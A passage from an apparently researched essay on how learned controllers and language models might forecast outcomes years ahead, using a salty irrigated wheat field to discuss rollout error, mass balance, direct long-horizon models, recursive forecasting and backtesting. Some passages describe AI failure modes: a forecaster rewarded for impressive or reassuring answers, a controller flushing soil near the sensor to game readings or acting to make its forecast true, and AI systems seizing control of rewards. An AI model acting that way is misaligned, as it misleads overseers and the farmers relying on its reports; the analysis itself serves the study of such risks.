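The controller also has to know what 7.5 tonnes of salt does to wheat. Since its training never included soil that salty, it could correctly predict the amount of salt in year 15 and still expect a good harvest. A controller built from a language model might know from agronomy texts that wheat can't tolerate that much salt, and it could combine this with its own measurements. The second premise would then fail for both facts the controller needs, but the controller would still have to put them together to answer the overseer.

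## Simulating further and other ways to reach an answer

The irrigation controller could keep its simulation running past day 7 to find out whether the wheat will fail by year 15. It doesn't have to, because on this field a single division gives the true answer, 7.5 / 0.5 = 15 years. This contradicts the argument's third premise, that simulating further is the only way for the controller to reach an answer.

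### Running a one-step model for years

A model that predicts one day ahead can simulate any number of days by starting each step from its previous prediction. Richens and colleagues point out that such a one-step model is enough to predict the future under any policy, provided that the state includes everything that affects what happens next. Computing time isn't a serious obstacle, since a 15-year rollout has only as many steps as 782 of the controller's week-long rollouts.

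The difficulty with simulating further is that errors can accumulate. Suppose that, whatever the state, the model's predicted distribution for the next day is within ε of the true one, where distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. After T days, the distance is at most Tε. To see why, imagine the model and the real field running side by side, matched so that they agree as often as possible. They diverge on any given day with probability at most ε, so the chance that they have diverged by day T is at most Tε.

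With a daily error of ε = 0.001, the predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.1 after 100 days. After 15 years, the bound Tε is about 5.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in year 15, the daily error would have to be below 0.00002.

The newer pump from the previous section, which has a 0.001 chance of failing each day, shows that the worst case can happen. A model in which the pump never fails underestimates the daily chance of failure by 0.001, the chance of at least one failure over 100 days by 0.095, and the chance over 15 years by 0.996.

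Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a similar guarantee for values, which researchers call the simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) dates it to 2002. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R, that the model's rewards are wrong by at most ε_r and that its predicted distributions are wrong by at most ε. For any policy, the value computed with the model then differs from the true value by at most

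ε_r/(1−γ) + γεR/(1−γ)².

The survey describes this error as growing with the square of the effective horizon, whereas *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as linear. The two are compatible because the largest possible value, R/(1−γ), also grows with the effective horizon, so the error grows linearly as a share of that value.

With ε = 0.001 and correct rewards, the lemma limits the error at γ = 0.99 to 9.9 days' growth out of a possible 100. At γ = 0.9999 the limit is 99,990 days, which is more than the possible 10,000 and so doesn't constrain the error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) derives a tighter bound that rises less than proportionally with ε, but the error can still be very large. If the crop dies for good when the pump fails, the field's true value at γ = 0.9999 is only 909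 days' growth, while a model without failures gives 10,000.

The lemma is also of little use for answering the overseer's question when γ is low. At γ = 0.99, a model can be completely wrong about year 15 and still satisfy the limit of 9.9 days, because growth in year 15 contributes almost nothing to the value.

### When errors fade and when they grow

All of these are upper bounds, and many rollouts do much better. The bounds also measure error in a way that suits discrete states, such as a pump's, better than continuous quantities, such as the amount of salt. Suppose 12.3 kilograms of salt per hectare will drain away tomorrow and the model predicts exactly 12.4. The model gives the true amount zero probability, so ε is 1, the largest possible error. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this kind of mismatch may explain why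 long rollouts have a worse reputation than the theory implies. The one-step error may be of the wrong kind even before errors accumulate.

For a quantity like salt, it makes more sense to measure error in tonnes. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this type for systems without chance. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the error after k steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)),

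where L is the largest factor by which one step of the real system can multiply the difference between two states. The table uses ε = 0.001 and three illustrative values of L.

| L | Limit after 7 steps | After 100 steps | After 5,475 steps | Behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 | Soil moisture |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 5.5 | Salt in the soil |
| 1.1 | 0.009 | 138 | Over 10²⁰⁰ | Weather |

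After a week the three limits are almost the same, so a test of weekly rollouts would reveal little about which kind of system the model describes.

Errors in soil moisture fade because wet soil loses water faster than dry soil. An error in the amount of salt persists, and each day's new error adds to it. The weather is chaotic, so small differences grow until two forecasts are unrelated. In a real system the growth eventually stops because rainfall has a limited range, but by then the forecast for a particular day is useless. A model could still correctly predict the average rainfall in June of year 15, which depends far more on the climate than on today's weather.

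Discounting can limit the effect of growing errors on a planner's values, but it doesn't make the planner's predictions more accurate. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) studies environments made of connected parts, where an error in one part can spread to others. Its bound on the loss from planning grows exponentially with the number of steps once γρ exceeds 1, where γ is the discount factor and ρ is the long-run factor by which errors grow per step. With γ = 0.99 and errors that grow by 1% a step, γρ is 0.9999, so the effect of an early error on the planner's values shrinks with time. In a prediction for day 5,475, the same error would have grown by a factor of about 5 × 10²³.

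The controller's reactions also affect the error, because a wrong state in the rollout leads to a different action. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) allows for this by using a larger growth factor when the policy responds strongly to changes in the state. This factor again describes the worst case. The irrigation controller, for example, waters less when the soil is wet, which shrinks errors in moisture.

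### A small error in drainage

In the salt case, errors neither fade nor grow by themselves, but even a small one greatly shifts the predicted date of the crop failure. Each year 5 tonnes of salt come in and 4.5 tonnes drain out, so 0.5 tonnes build up. A 10% error in drainage is 0.45 tonnes, which is 90% of the buildup.

| Error in the model's drainage | Predicted yearly gain | Predicted crop failure | Error in salt after 100 days |
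|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 0.95 tonnes | 7.9 years | 0.12 tonnes |
| 5% too low | 0.725 tonnes | 10.3 years | 0.06 tonnes |
| None | 0.5 tonnes | 15 years | 0 |
| 5% too high | 0.275 tonnes | 27 years | 0.06 tonnes |
| 10% too high | 0.05 tonnes | 150 years | 0.12 tonnes |

If the model overestimates drainage by more than 11%, the rollout predicts that salt never builds up. Predicting the date to within a year requires a drainage figure accurate to about 0.7%.

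After 100 days, even the 10% error changes the salt by only 0.12 tonnes per hectare. The soil can hold 7.5 tonnes per hectare before the wheat fails, so the error would not show up in one season's rewards.

### How learned simulators hold up

Researchers often avoid long rollouts. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that some limit them to fewer than 10 steps because errors compound. Developers of video world models have recently tested much longer rollouts. These models generate video in response to the actions of a user or robot and build each new stretch on their own earlier output.

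*WorldRoamBench* (2026) ran twelve of these models for 60 seconds. Ten became less accurate over time on one measure. HY-World 1.5 fell from 97.9% to 74.7%, while LingBot-World 2.0 fell only from 98.1% to 94.1%. Yume 1.5 had the best initial image quality but then deteriorated considerably. *WorldProbe* (2026) found a similar spread among ten models. Earlier models tended to collapse in long sessions, while newer ones generally kept a higher minimum quality.

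*Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) compared twelve versions of a world model for robot manipulation that compressed images in different ways. The main tests lasted 4.8 seconds, but the paper also ran the models for 64 seconds, or 1,280 frames, and none collapsed. The version based on a system called Wan 2.2 was the best in the first few seconds, but it drifted fastest and was the worst over the long run. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real video rose by 14.5 points a second for this version and by 0.8 to 2.7 for the others.

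*Nano World Models* (2026) found that using more computation on each frame made long rollouts more faithful, although errors still accumulated.

Often nobody knows what the correct future frame would be, which makes long rollouts hard to score. *WorldCycle* (2026) avoids this problem with sequences of actions that ought to end where they began, such as turning left and then back again. Any difference between the first and last frames must come from the model. The longest runs have 381 frames. The test misses some errors, since a model that ignored every action would also end where it began. It also helps little with processes that nobody can reverse in the simulation, such as years of salt buildup.

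These results partly support the fourth premise. Accuracy over a few steps is a poor guide to accuracy over many, as MuZero's drift in Atari also suggested. But long rollouts don't always fail, since the best models now last for over a thousand frames. Most of these tests measure image quality or response to actions over about a minute, and a model can still produce sharp images while getting the outcome wrong, for example by showing a living wheat field when the crop should be dead.

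*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists ways to limit compounding error, including returning regularly to real observations. A robot can do this because it receives a new image every moment, but the overseer wants the answer before any observations from year 15 exist. Another method is to train several models and compare their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats agreement as a reason for confidence and disagreement as a warning that the models may be predicting outside the range of their data. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the models were trained on the same seasons on clean soil, because they could all miss the same damage.

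### Mass balance

A farmer could answer the overseer's question without simulating a single day. Irrigation neither creates nor destroys salt, so after T years the soil contains

starting salt + T × (yearly inflow − yearly drainage).

This is a mass balance, which works like the bookkeeping for a bank account. It doesn't require predicting each day's moisture or the crop's growth, so errors in those predictions can't accumulate. But the result depends on the drainage figure as much as before, and a 10% error in that figure can still give an answer anywhere from 8 to 150 years.

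Measuring the salt in the soil is a better way to find the yearly gain than subtracting two uncertain numbers. As described earlier, if the readings show a gain of 0.5 tonnes in a year, to within 0.1 tonnes, the failure is between 12.5 and 19 years away. A gain of 1.5 tonnes over three years, also measured to within 0.1 tonnes, narrows the range to about 14 to 16 years.

A mass balance can also expose a bad simulator. Suppose the learned model has the right inflow and drainage but loses an extra thousandth of the soil's salt each day, for no physical reason. After a 120-day season that starts with clean soil, its prediction is only 9 kilograms per hectare too low. But in a long rollout, the predicted salt levels off at about 1.4 tonnes and the wheat never fails. Adding up the salt that enters and leaves would reveal the missing amount, and designers could build the model to conserve salt.

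### Equilibrium

Some questions are about where a process ends up. For these it can be enough to find the point at which inflow equals outflow.

Suppose that on a neighboring field, drainage removes salt at a yearly rate of half the amount in the soil, while irrigation still adds 5 tonnes a year. The salt stops rising when the two flows match, at 5 / 0.5 = 10 tonnes. This is above the 7.5 tonnes wheat tolerates, so the crop will fail. If the rate were 80%, the salt would settle at 6.25 tonnes and the wheat would survive.

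The answer is much less sensitive to errors than it was on the original field. A 10% error in the drainage rate puts the resting point anywhere from 9.1 to 11.1 tonnes, and the wheat fails in every case. The starting amount doesn't affect the resting point.

Equilibrium reasoning gives no date, however, so the overseer also needs to know how quickly the process settles. At a rate of 50% a year, any initial difference from the resting point shrinks to less than a thousandth of its original size within 15 years. The original field has no resting point, because drainage there removes a fixed amount that is less than the inflow. For that field, this method shows at most that the wheat will eventually fail.

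### Similar past cases

The overseer might also ask what happened to similar fields. If farmers had irrigated 40 nearby fields from the same canal for 15 years and 31 no longer grew wheat, a first estimate of the risk would be 78%. With so few fields, the true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%. This estimate doesn't require a model of salt, and it includes causes of failure that a salt model would miss.

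An answer based on past fields depends on whether those fields are similar. They may have had different drainage, or people may have watered them less than the controller does. Records can also leave out fields that farmers abandoned early. For a practice that is only five years old, no case has lasted long enough to show what happens in year 15.

So the word "only" makes the third premise false, though the premise may be right that the controller has no stored answer. The controller may well still reach one by a short calculation or a comparison if it has the right facts, and a controller built from a language model is more likely to have them than one trained only on crop growth. A language model can also describe the field "fifteen years later" in its next sentence, without simulating the days in between, but nothing then ensures that the description agrees with the salt balance.

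### Learning to predict the distant future directly

Designers can also train a model to predict the distant future in one step. The simplest such model is a general value function, which estimates the discounted total of any chosen signal under a given policy, as an ordinary value function does for reward. If the signal is 1 on every day when the soil has more than 7.5 tonnes of salt and 0 otherwise, the correct discounted total for the irrigated field at γ = 0.9999 is about 5,800 days.

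Peter Dayan's successor representation, from 1993, does this for every state at once. For each state x, it gives the expected discounted number of future visits to x. The learning rule is like the one for values:

M(x | s, a) = the expected value of [1 if s′ is x, otherwise 0] + γM(x | s′),

where s′ is the state that follows. A table of this kind works only when there are few enough states to list.

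*Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) extended the idea to continuous quantities with the γ-model. If a process stops each day with probability 1−γ, a γ-model generates samples of the state in which it stops. With γ = 0.99, a one-step model would need 299 steps to have a 95% chance of reaching the stopping time, whereas the γ-model needs one pass through a neural network.

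Training uses only records of single steps. For a real step from s to s′, the target is s′ with probability 1−γ, and otherwise a sample from the model's own prediction starting at s′. Information about later states thus passes back to earlier ones, as it does in a value function.

A γ-model avoids long chains of predictions when it is used, but it learns from its own earlier predictions in training, so errors can build up there instead. Janner and colleagues write that compounding error "cannot be eliminated entirely". Their experiments covered tasks with a low to moderate number of dimensions. In control tasks, an agent that used a γ-model learned about twice as fast as a standard method without a model.

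A γ-model also omits the date. Janner and colleagues show that an agent doesn't need dates to choose well, but the overseer asked about year 15. With a perfect γ-model at γ = 0.9999, ruined soil would appear in 58% of samples both for the irrigated field and for a field with a 58% chance of being ruined tomorrow and no risk after that. A second model with γ = 0.999 could separate the two cases, since ruined soil would appear in 0.4% of its samples for the irrigated field and 58% for the other.

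### Longer direct predictions since 2025

*Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier models of this kind struggled beyond 20 to 50 steps. Its method uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into a realistic sample. An earlier version of the model supplies the direction of each small change as well as the final sample, which makes the training signal less noisy.

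They tested it on simulated robots and a maze, using 10 million recorded steps. For each task they fixed one policy, ran it for 1,000 steps from 64 starting states, and compared the states it visited with the model's predictions. The table gives the mean squared error in estimated values at an effective horizon of 100 steps. The last two columns show older types of network.

| Environment | New method | Basic flow matching | Adversarial network | Variational autoencoder |
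|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 135 | 229 | 2,463 | 1,284 |
| Maze | 9 | 356 | 1,257 | 1,822 |
| Quadruped | 142 | 525 | 2,635 | 1,156 |
| Walker | 28 | 225 | 3,691 | 2,458 |

A model trained for one policy can't predict what would happen if the farmer halved the watering. An older approach, in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019), predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once, but a prediction for year 15 would require specifying 5,475 actions. The model in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a description of the policy and a discount factor as inputs, so one network covers many policies and horizons. An additional training rule makes its long-range predictions consistent with its shorter-range ones.

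At γ = 0.995, an effective horizon of 200 steps, this rule reduced prediction error by 28% for one type of policy in the largest maze, and fewer predictions passed through walls. The planner's success rate rose by only about 5% on average in relative terms, because it used effective horizons of 50 to 100 steps, at which the model was already good enough. This is direct evidence for the first premise, since the planner gained little from better predictions beyond its horizon and there was hardly any reason to improve them for the sake of task performance.

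A model can also be trained to predict the state on a chosen date. Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, trained a model that takes the number of steps, n, as an input. For n = 1, it learns from the real next state. For longer horizons, its prediction for n+1 steps from today is trained to match its prediction for n steps from tomorrow. If each step is a day, an overseer could enter n = 5,475 to get a prediction for 15 years from now.

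However, the model was not trained to predict that far ahead, since the published settings cap large values of n and the average horizon in training was under 10 steps. On 25 long tasks, agents using the model succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 16% for a γ-model and 5% for rollouts of a one-step model. In a giant maze with a simulated humanoid, the success rate was 10%, while a method that used recorded trajectories directly reached 46%. Chung and colleagues name scarce data and limited network capacity as obstacles to longer predictions.

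Longer horizons also reduce the share of real data in the training target. In the γ-model's rule, the real next state has a weight of 1−γ, which is 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.01% at γ = 0.9999. The rest comes from the model's own predictions. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) increases the share of real data by also training on states that occur many steps later in the same recording. This introduces some bias, because recordings are short and each follows a single policy.

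They also show that such a model can predict states that no single recording reaches, by joining the end of one recording to the middle of another. Training policies with these predicted states as goals raised success on navigation tasks from 31% to 79%.

The irrigation controller's seasons all begin with clean soil and end with at most about 0.16 tonnes of salt, so no recording shows what happens between that level and 7.5 tonnes. Suppose the designers recorded one season on each of a hundred fields, with salt ranging from 0 to 8 tonnes. A direct model could then, in principle, learn how clean soil becomes ruined over 15 years, even though each recording lasts only 120 days. This model could use a discount factor of 0.9999 even if the controller's objective used 0.99.

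### Which questions need a rollout

| The overseer's question | A suitable method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| When will the salt reach 7.5 tonnes? | Mass balance | The yearly gain in salt |
| Will the salt level off below 7.5 tonnes? | Equilibrium | The inflow and the share that drains away |
| How often do fields like this fail within 15 years? | Past cases | Records of similar fields |
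| How likely is ruined soil n days from now under this policy? | Direct prediction | A model trained for that horizon, with data on salty soil |
| Will it rain on 1 June in year 15? | Average from weather records | Records of past Junes |
| Will the farmer be able to flush the field in time? | Rollout | How wet and dry years follow one another |

Unlike the other questions, the last one depends on the order of events. Suppose the farmer can wash the salt out once it reaches 5 tonnes, but only in a year when the reservoir is full. The salt reaches 5 tonnes after 10 years, which leaves five yearly chances before the wheat fails. If each year has an independent 50% chance of a full reservoir, the farmer has a 3% chance of missing all five. If half of all years are still dry but each dry year has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability rises to 20%. The average amount of water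 is the same in both cases, so the average alone isn't enough to calculate the risk.

This example is simple enough to solve by hand. With a few more conditions, such as a farmer who changes crops when prices fall or a controller that waters less as salt rises, it is more practical to run many simulated futures and count the failures. These simulations can use yearly steps, which cuts each rollout from 5,475 steps to 15 and makes each step easier to check against yearly records. The controller's own model takes daily steps, so somebody would first have to build or train a yearly one.

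## Training and testing forecasts that take years to resolve

A model with yearly steps needs yearly outcomes to learn from, and a forecast about year 15 normally can't be checked for 15 years. The argument's fourth premise is that an agent without this feedback hasn't learned to simulate that far ahead well. Poor long-range forecasts seem to support this premise, but they could also result from training that rewarded answers that looked good, even though the agent could have given better ones.

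### Unable to forecast, or rewarded for something else

*Recursive forecasting*, Arun's 2026 post for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, illustrates the difference with an invented model called Requiem. In the story, set in 2032, Requiem's forecasts for one or two weeks ahead are excellent, and at one month it still beats the best human forecasters. Its three-month forecast of a presidential election is more polished than any of these, with thorough reasoning and less hedging, but it turns out to be wrong, even on intermediate questions of the kind Requiem usually gets right.

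In training, Requiem always received its reward soon after answering. If a question resolved within about a month, the reward depended on the outcome. If it took longer, a reward model (a network trained to grade answers) judged the forecast immediately. Requiem was largely capable of forecasting the election, but training had taught it to write impressive answers to such longer-term questions. Arun calls this a failure of elicitation, meaning that the developers didn't get the model to use an ability it had.

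Two irrigation controllers could likewise give the same false answer about the wheat for different reasons. One has never learned what salt does to a crop and needs data from salty fields. The other, built from a language model, could predict that the wheat will fail, but its developers rewarded it for reassuring reports that farmers liked. More data about salt won't help the second controller much if the reward stays the same.

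A little extra training could help show whether a model that forecasts poorly over long periods lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. In an online exchange with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano considered a model that predicts one day ahead, which developers want to use to predict 10 or 100 days ahead. He expected it to fail at first over the longer periods, but thought moderate fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples) might improve it greatly. If a few hundred resolved questions make a model much more accurate on unrelated topics, it probably had most of the knowledge already, since so few examples can't teach it how crops, elections and markets work. If accuracy rises slowly and only on topics like those in the examples, the model is more likely to be learning new facts.

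However, a model's score can improve quickly without the model getting better at telling which fields will fail. From a few hundred questions, it may learn only that dramatic events are rarer than it had predicted, and lower all its probabilities. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) checked for this in language models trained to forecast share prices. Most of the gain in the numerical score came from predicting price changes of a more realistic size. But the trained 8-billion-parameter model still scored better than forecasts rescaled by a constant, and it lost much of its advantage when its forecasts were shuffled among questions with the same horizon. Training had therefore also improved how well each forecast fitted its own question.

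An overseer can also compare an agent's answers with each other. Suppose a controller correctly forecasts that the soil will gain half a tonne of salt each year and says wheat fails at 7.5 tonnes, but also says the field will be fine in year 15. The controller has the knowledge to predict the failure but hasn't used it, and the overseer can't tell from the contradiction whether the cause is its rewards or weak reasoning.

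Christiano and Ngo disagreed about how much to expect from models trained on short periods. Ngo pointed out that doing something over a year is often a different task from doing it over 100 minutes, but he thought prediction might be an exception, depending on what the model has to predict. Christiano called it a wide-open empirical question whether a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes would also predict well over 1,000 minutes. He noted that training on periods from one second to one month covers about six orders of magnitude, and two years is only about one more. By the same count, 15 years is a little over two more.

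*Toto 2.0* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, with models that forecast series of measurements. The researchers had models of five sizes forecast mixtures of regular waves up to 8,192 steps ahead, although the training context was 4,096 steps. The smallest model, with 4 million parameters, collapsed beyond its training context. A model with 313 million parameters kept the pattern for 4,096 steps and then lost it, while the two largest, with 1 billion and 2.5 billion, kept it throughout. As with MuZero in Go, training on short stretches didn't rule out good long forecasts. But regular waves only repeat after step 4,096, whereas the important event on the irrigated field happens for the first time in year 15. The paper describes the experiment as a test of stability, not of extrapolation to new dynamics.

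### Scoring each forecast against the next one

As a remedy for a model like Requiem, Arun proposes recursive forecasting, which replaces one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. In August, the model forecasts what it will predict in September, and in September it forecasts what it will predict in October. In October, it forecasts the election. The developers score each forecast against the next one, and the last forecast against the election result.

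One way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, which *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table uses invented percentages and assumes that the candidate wins.

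| Date of forecast | Chance of a win | The developers compare it with | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 60% | The September forecast, 70% | 0.010 |
| 7 September | 70% | The October forecast, 55% | 0.023 |
| 7 October | 55% | The result, 100% | 0.203 |

The model never waits more than a month for its reward. In October it does best by giving its honest probability, because the developers will compare that with the result. In September it can expect an honest forecast in October, so its best prediction of that forecast is its own current estimate of the result. The same reasoning applies in August. If the model can foresee in August a mistake it would make in September, it will have a reason to avoid the mistake in September, provided it can still recognize it. The developers explain this to the model, because the method depends on the model knowing how it will earn its reward.

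The procedure closely resembles temporal difference learning, the method by which a value function learns from the value of the next state. Its rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. In the election example, s is the situation in August and s′ the situation in September. V is the forecast, r is 0 because no result arrives in between, and γ is 1 because there is no discounting. With α = 0.1, the August estimate moves from 60% to 61%.

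Temporal difference learning builds up an ability through many corrections, whereas Arun mainly wants to bring out an ability the model already has. Arun hopes that explaining the rewards will work fairly well even before any training. If the model can't yet forecast well, carrying out the training would also teach it how. The method relies on a desire for reward or something similar, so it isn't meant for every badly elicited model. It wouldn't help with one that simply wants to please the person asking.

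### How a small preference adds up

Suppose the model slightly prefers to give high probabilities, perhaps because it likes to sound optimistic. Arun describes this as a bonus added to the reward. With the Brier score, the model then chooses its forecast p to maximize the expected value of

−(p − x)² + b × p,

where x is the next forecast and b is the strength of the preference. The maximum is at p = (the expected value of x) + b/2. A preference of b = 0.02 therefore adds 0.01 to the forecast.

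Suppose the October forecast is 0.01 too high. The September forecast predicts the October forecast, so it inherits that error and adds another 0.01. The August forecast, the first in the chain, does the same and is 0.03 too high. A 15-year chain of quarterly forecasts has 60 links, so at 0.01 per link its first forecast would be 0.60 too high. A single direct forecast, scored against the outcome, would be off by only 0.01.

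The logarithmic score gives a different pattern. It rewards the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The best forecast is then the p that satisfies

p = (the expected value of x) + b × p × (1 − p),

so the addition is small when p is close to 0 or 1. The table shows the first forecast in the chain for two events, with b = 0.02.

| Links in the chain | True chance 30%, Brier | True chance 30%, logarithmic | True chance 1%, Brier | True chance 1%, logarithmic |
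|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 30.4% | 2% | 1.02% |
| 3 | 33% | 31.3% | 4% | 1.06% |
| 60 | 90% | 59% | 61% | 3.3% |

Arun notes that the bias grows with the number of links, linearly under the Brier score and exponentially under the logarithmic score. The exponential growth is less harmful here because each link multiplies the odds by only about 1.02. For a rare disaster, the choice of score could determine whether the overseer panics. However, the two scores use different scales, so a preference of 0.02 isn't equally strong in both.

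Lack of ability doesn't accumulate in this way. If nobody could forecast the election well in October, that ignorance reduces the accuracy of the August forecast only once, however many links there are.

Training works against the bias because each biased forecast differs from the next in a predictable direction. An overseer can check for this without waiting for the outcome. Unbiased forecasts move up and down as news arrives, but they don't drift on average. Forecasts with the Brier bias fall by an average of 0.01 per link as the date approaches. If a forecast typically changes by 0.1 in a quarter, it takes about 400 independent changes for an average drift of 0.01 to reach twice its standard error. That is a lot for one field, but a water authority with hundreds of fields could collect enough, although their changes aren't fully independent because a wet year affects every field at once.

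### A chain without an outcome

A new chain of forecasts about an outcome 15 years away can't be checked against that outcome for 15 years. Until then, training rewards agreement between successive forecasts, and Arun stresses that without the final outcome a model could predict anything, as long as its later predictions agreed. For example, a controller that wrongly assumes salt is harmless to wheat might forecast every quarter that the crop will survive. Each of the first 59 comparisons would show perfect agreement with the next forecast, so an overseer watching for drift would get no warning before the sixtieth, when the forecast is compared with a dead field.

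Outcomes to train on arrive sooner when there are many similar cases at different stages. If the authority has fields with every level of salt, some of them will fail this quarter, and training can use those outcomes to correct forecasts for less salty fields, as in the earlier example of one season on each of a hundred fields. This doesn't work for an election or a new technology, because there is no similar collection of cases.

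Even when the outcome does arrive, it may not correct the model in the way developers want. Arun gives several conditions, and the controller could break all of them:

- **The measurement has to be sound.** A controller that predicts a low salt reading could flush only the soil around the sensor. The developers also need to keep control of the rewards. Arun worries about AI systems seizing that control, in which case a model might forecast whatever those systems would reward.
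- **The forecast shouldn't change the outcome much.** In one of Arun's stories, a forecast that AI companies will speed up leads each of them to speed up, which makes it true. Similarly, a farmer who hears that the wheat will fail may stop repairing the drains. The problem gets worse if the forecaster acts between forecasts, since the controller could water in whatever way makes its prediction correct.
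- **Nobody should use the forecast as a target.** If developers train a controller to maximize the predicted chance that the wheat survives, they may get a schedule that the forecaster misjudges, or one that interferes with the sensor.
- **The model has to believe the developers.** If it suspects that they will never carry out the scoring, it has no reason to be accurate and may go back to writing what looks good.

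### Training on the past

Developers can test 15-year forecasts without waiting 15 years by asking about events that have already happened. They can give a model only the information available in 2011, ask it about 2026 and score the answer immediately. This is called backtesting, and the same questions can also be used for training. A forecaster trained on them would lose reward for errors about distant effects, so the first premise would be false for it.

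The difficulty is keeping later information out of the forecasts. A language model may remember what happened, because its training text covers the period it is supposed to forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling the model to ignore later knowledge fails, since language models can't reliably judge which of their facts come from after the cutoff date. The paper's method splits a forecast's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one and keeps only those it can verify as predating the cutoff.

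The choice of questions can also give away answers, which Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call logical leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. For example, suppose a test in 2026 includes the question of whether a field will fail before 2040. If the test includes only questions that have already resolved, the answer must be yes, because nobody can confirm a no until 2040. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. News coverage can cause a related leak. If a company shuts down, journalists write less about its later results, so a program that generates questions from news articles will produce fewer questions about that company than a real forecaster would have been asked.

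Search engines also leak later information, even with a date filter. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, a search about American politics returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. A closing date can also be a clue, since a betting market may close early when the event happens. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) therefore gave its models the originally posted closing date rather than the actual one.

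Leaked information about outcomes does more harm in training than in testing, where it makes a model seem more accurate than it is. Training with leaks rewards the model for recalling answers or looking for clues to them, so the model might score well on past questions but have learned little about forecasting.

Long horizons make this harder. Most language models start their later training a few months after their text ends, which leaves only a few months of outcomes they haven't seen. Starting again with text that ends in 2022 would give about four years. For 15 years, developers would need a model trained on nothing written after 2011. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes removing all modern knowledge from an AI system as the dream experiment for testing long-term forecasts. Even then, only seven 15-year periods fit between 1911 and today without overlapping, so forecasts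 about wars or national economies would have few independent tests. A numerical model of salt is easier to test over long horizons. It isn't trained on historical text, so its designers can withhold the last 15 years of field records, and each period contains many fields.

Simulated worlds avoid both leaked answers and the wait for outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asked language models questions about the future of a simulated world. Nine models chosen for closer study used reports on the world's current state to answer questions about the present almost perfectly, with Brier scores below 0.032 and mostly 0.000. Their accuracy fell as the questions moved further into the future, which suggests that they had trouble forecasting, not understanding the reports. Across 30 models, scores in the simulation correlated at 0.43 with scores on real-world questions, so a good result in the simulation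 is only a moderate guide to real-world performance.

### A forecaster that does not water the field

Instead of asking the controller, the overseer can train a separate forecaster on decades of field records, rewarding it only for accuracy and leaving the controller unchanged. The forecaster can't water the field to make its predictions come true, though its published forecasts may still influence the farmer. It also needs information about how the controller waters, so the overseer has to supply the controller's schedule or let the forecaster query the controller's policy.

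The overseer's question is conditional because it assumes that watering continues as now. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement, and the Institute is preparing a new test.

Old records can also mislead a forecaster about cause and effect. Suppose farmers on badly drained land noticed the salt and watered less. Heavily watered fields would then mostly be those with good drainage, and heavy watering would look safer than it is. Comparing only fields with similar drainage would help, if the records included drainage. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries to answer causal questions by combining many conditional forecasts, but that no studies show how well this works.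 The Institute is investigating such questions with the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see the effect.

### What training on outcomes has achieved

Developers have already trained language models on real outcomes, mostly with questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used questions from one such market, Polymarket. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the training covered more than 110,000 resolved events and made a 14-billion-parameter model substantially more accurate. On 1,265 test questions, no single model had a better Brier score than the market. All the models made a profit in simulated betting, so their forecasts contained some information that the prices lacked. But when prices implied that an outcome was very likely or very unlikely, the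 best model was no better than chance at betting against them.

That model worked from information collected for it in advance. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model do its own searching during training and filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff. They used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, improved by 30 to 40%, and the model's search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 questions it scored 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model. A difference that small on so few questions is not good evidence that it forecasts better. The improvement in calibration is more interesting because it came from fairly few examples, as Christiano's suggestion would predict for a model that already knew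 a lot.

Neither result shows how the benefit of training changes with the horizon, but the study of share prices gives separate scores for short and long horizons. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3, a general language model | 48.9 | 57.4 |

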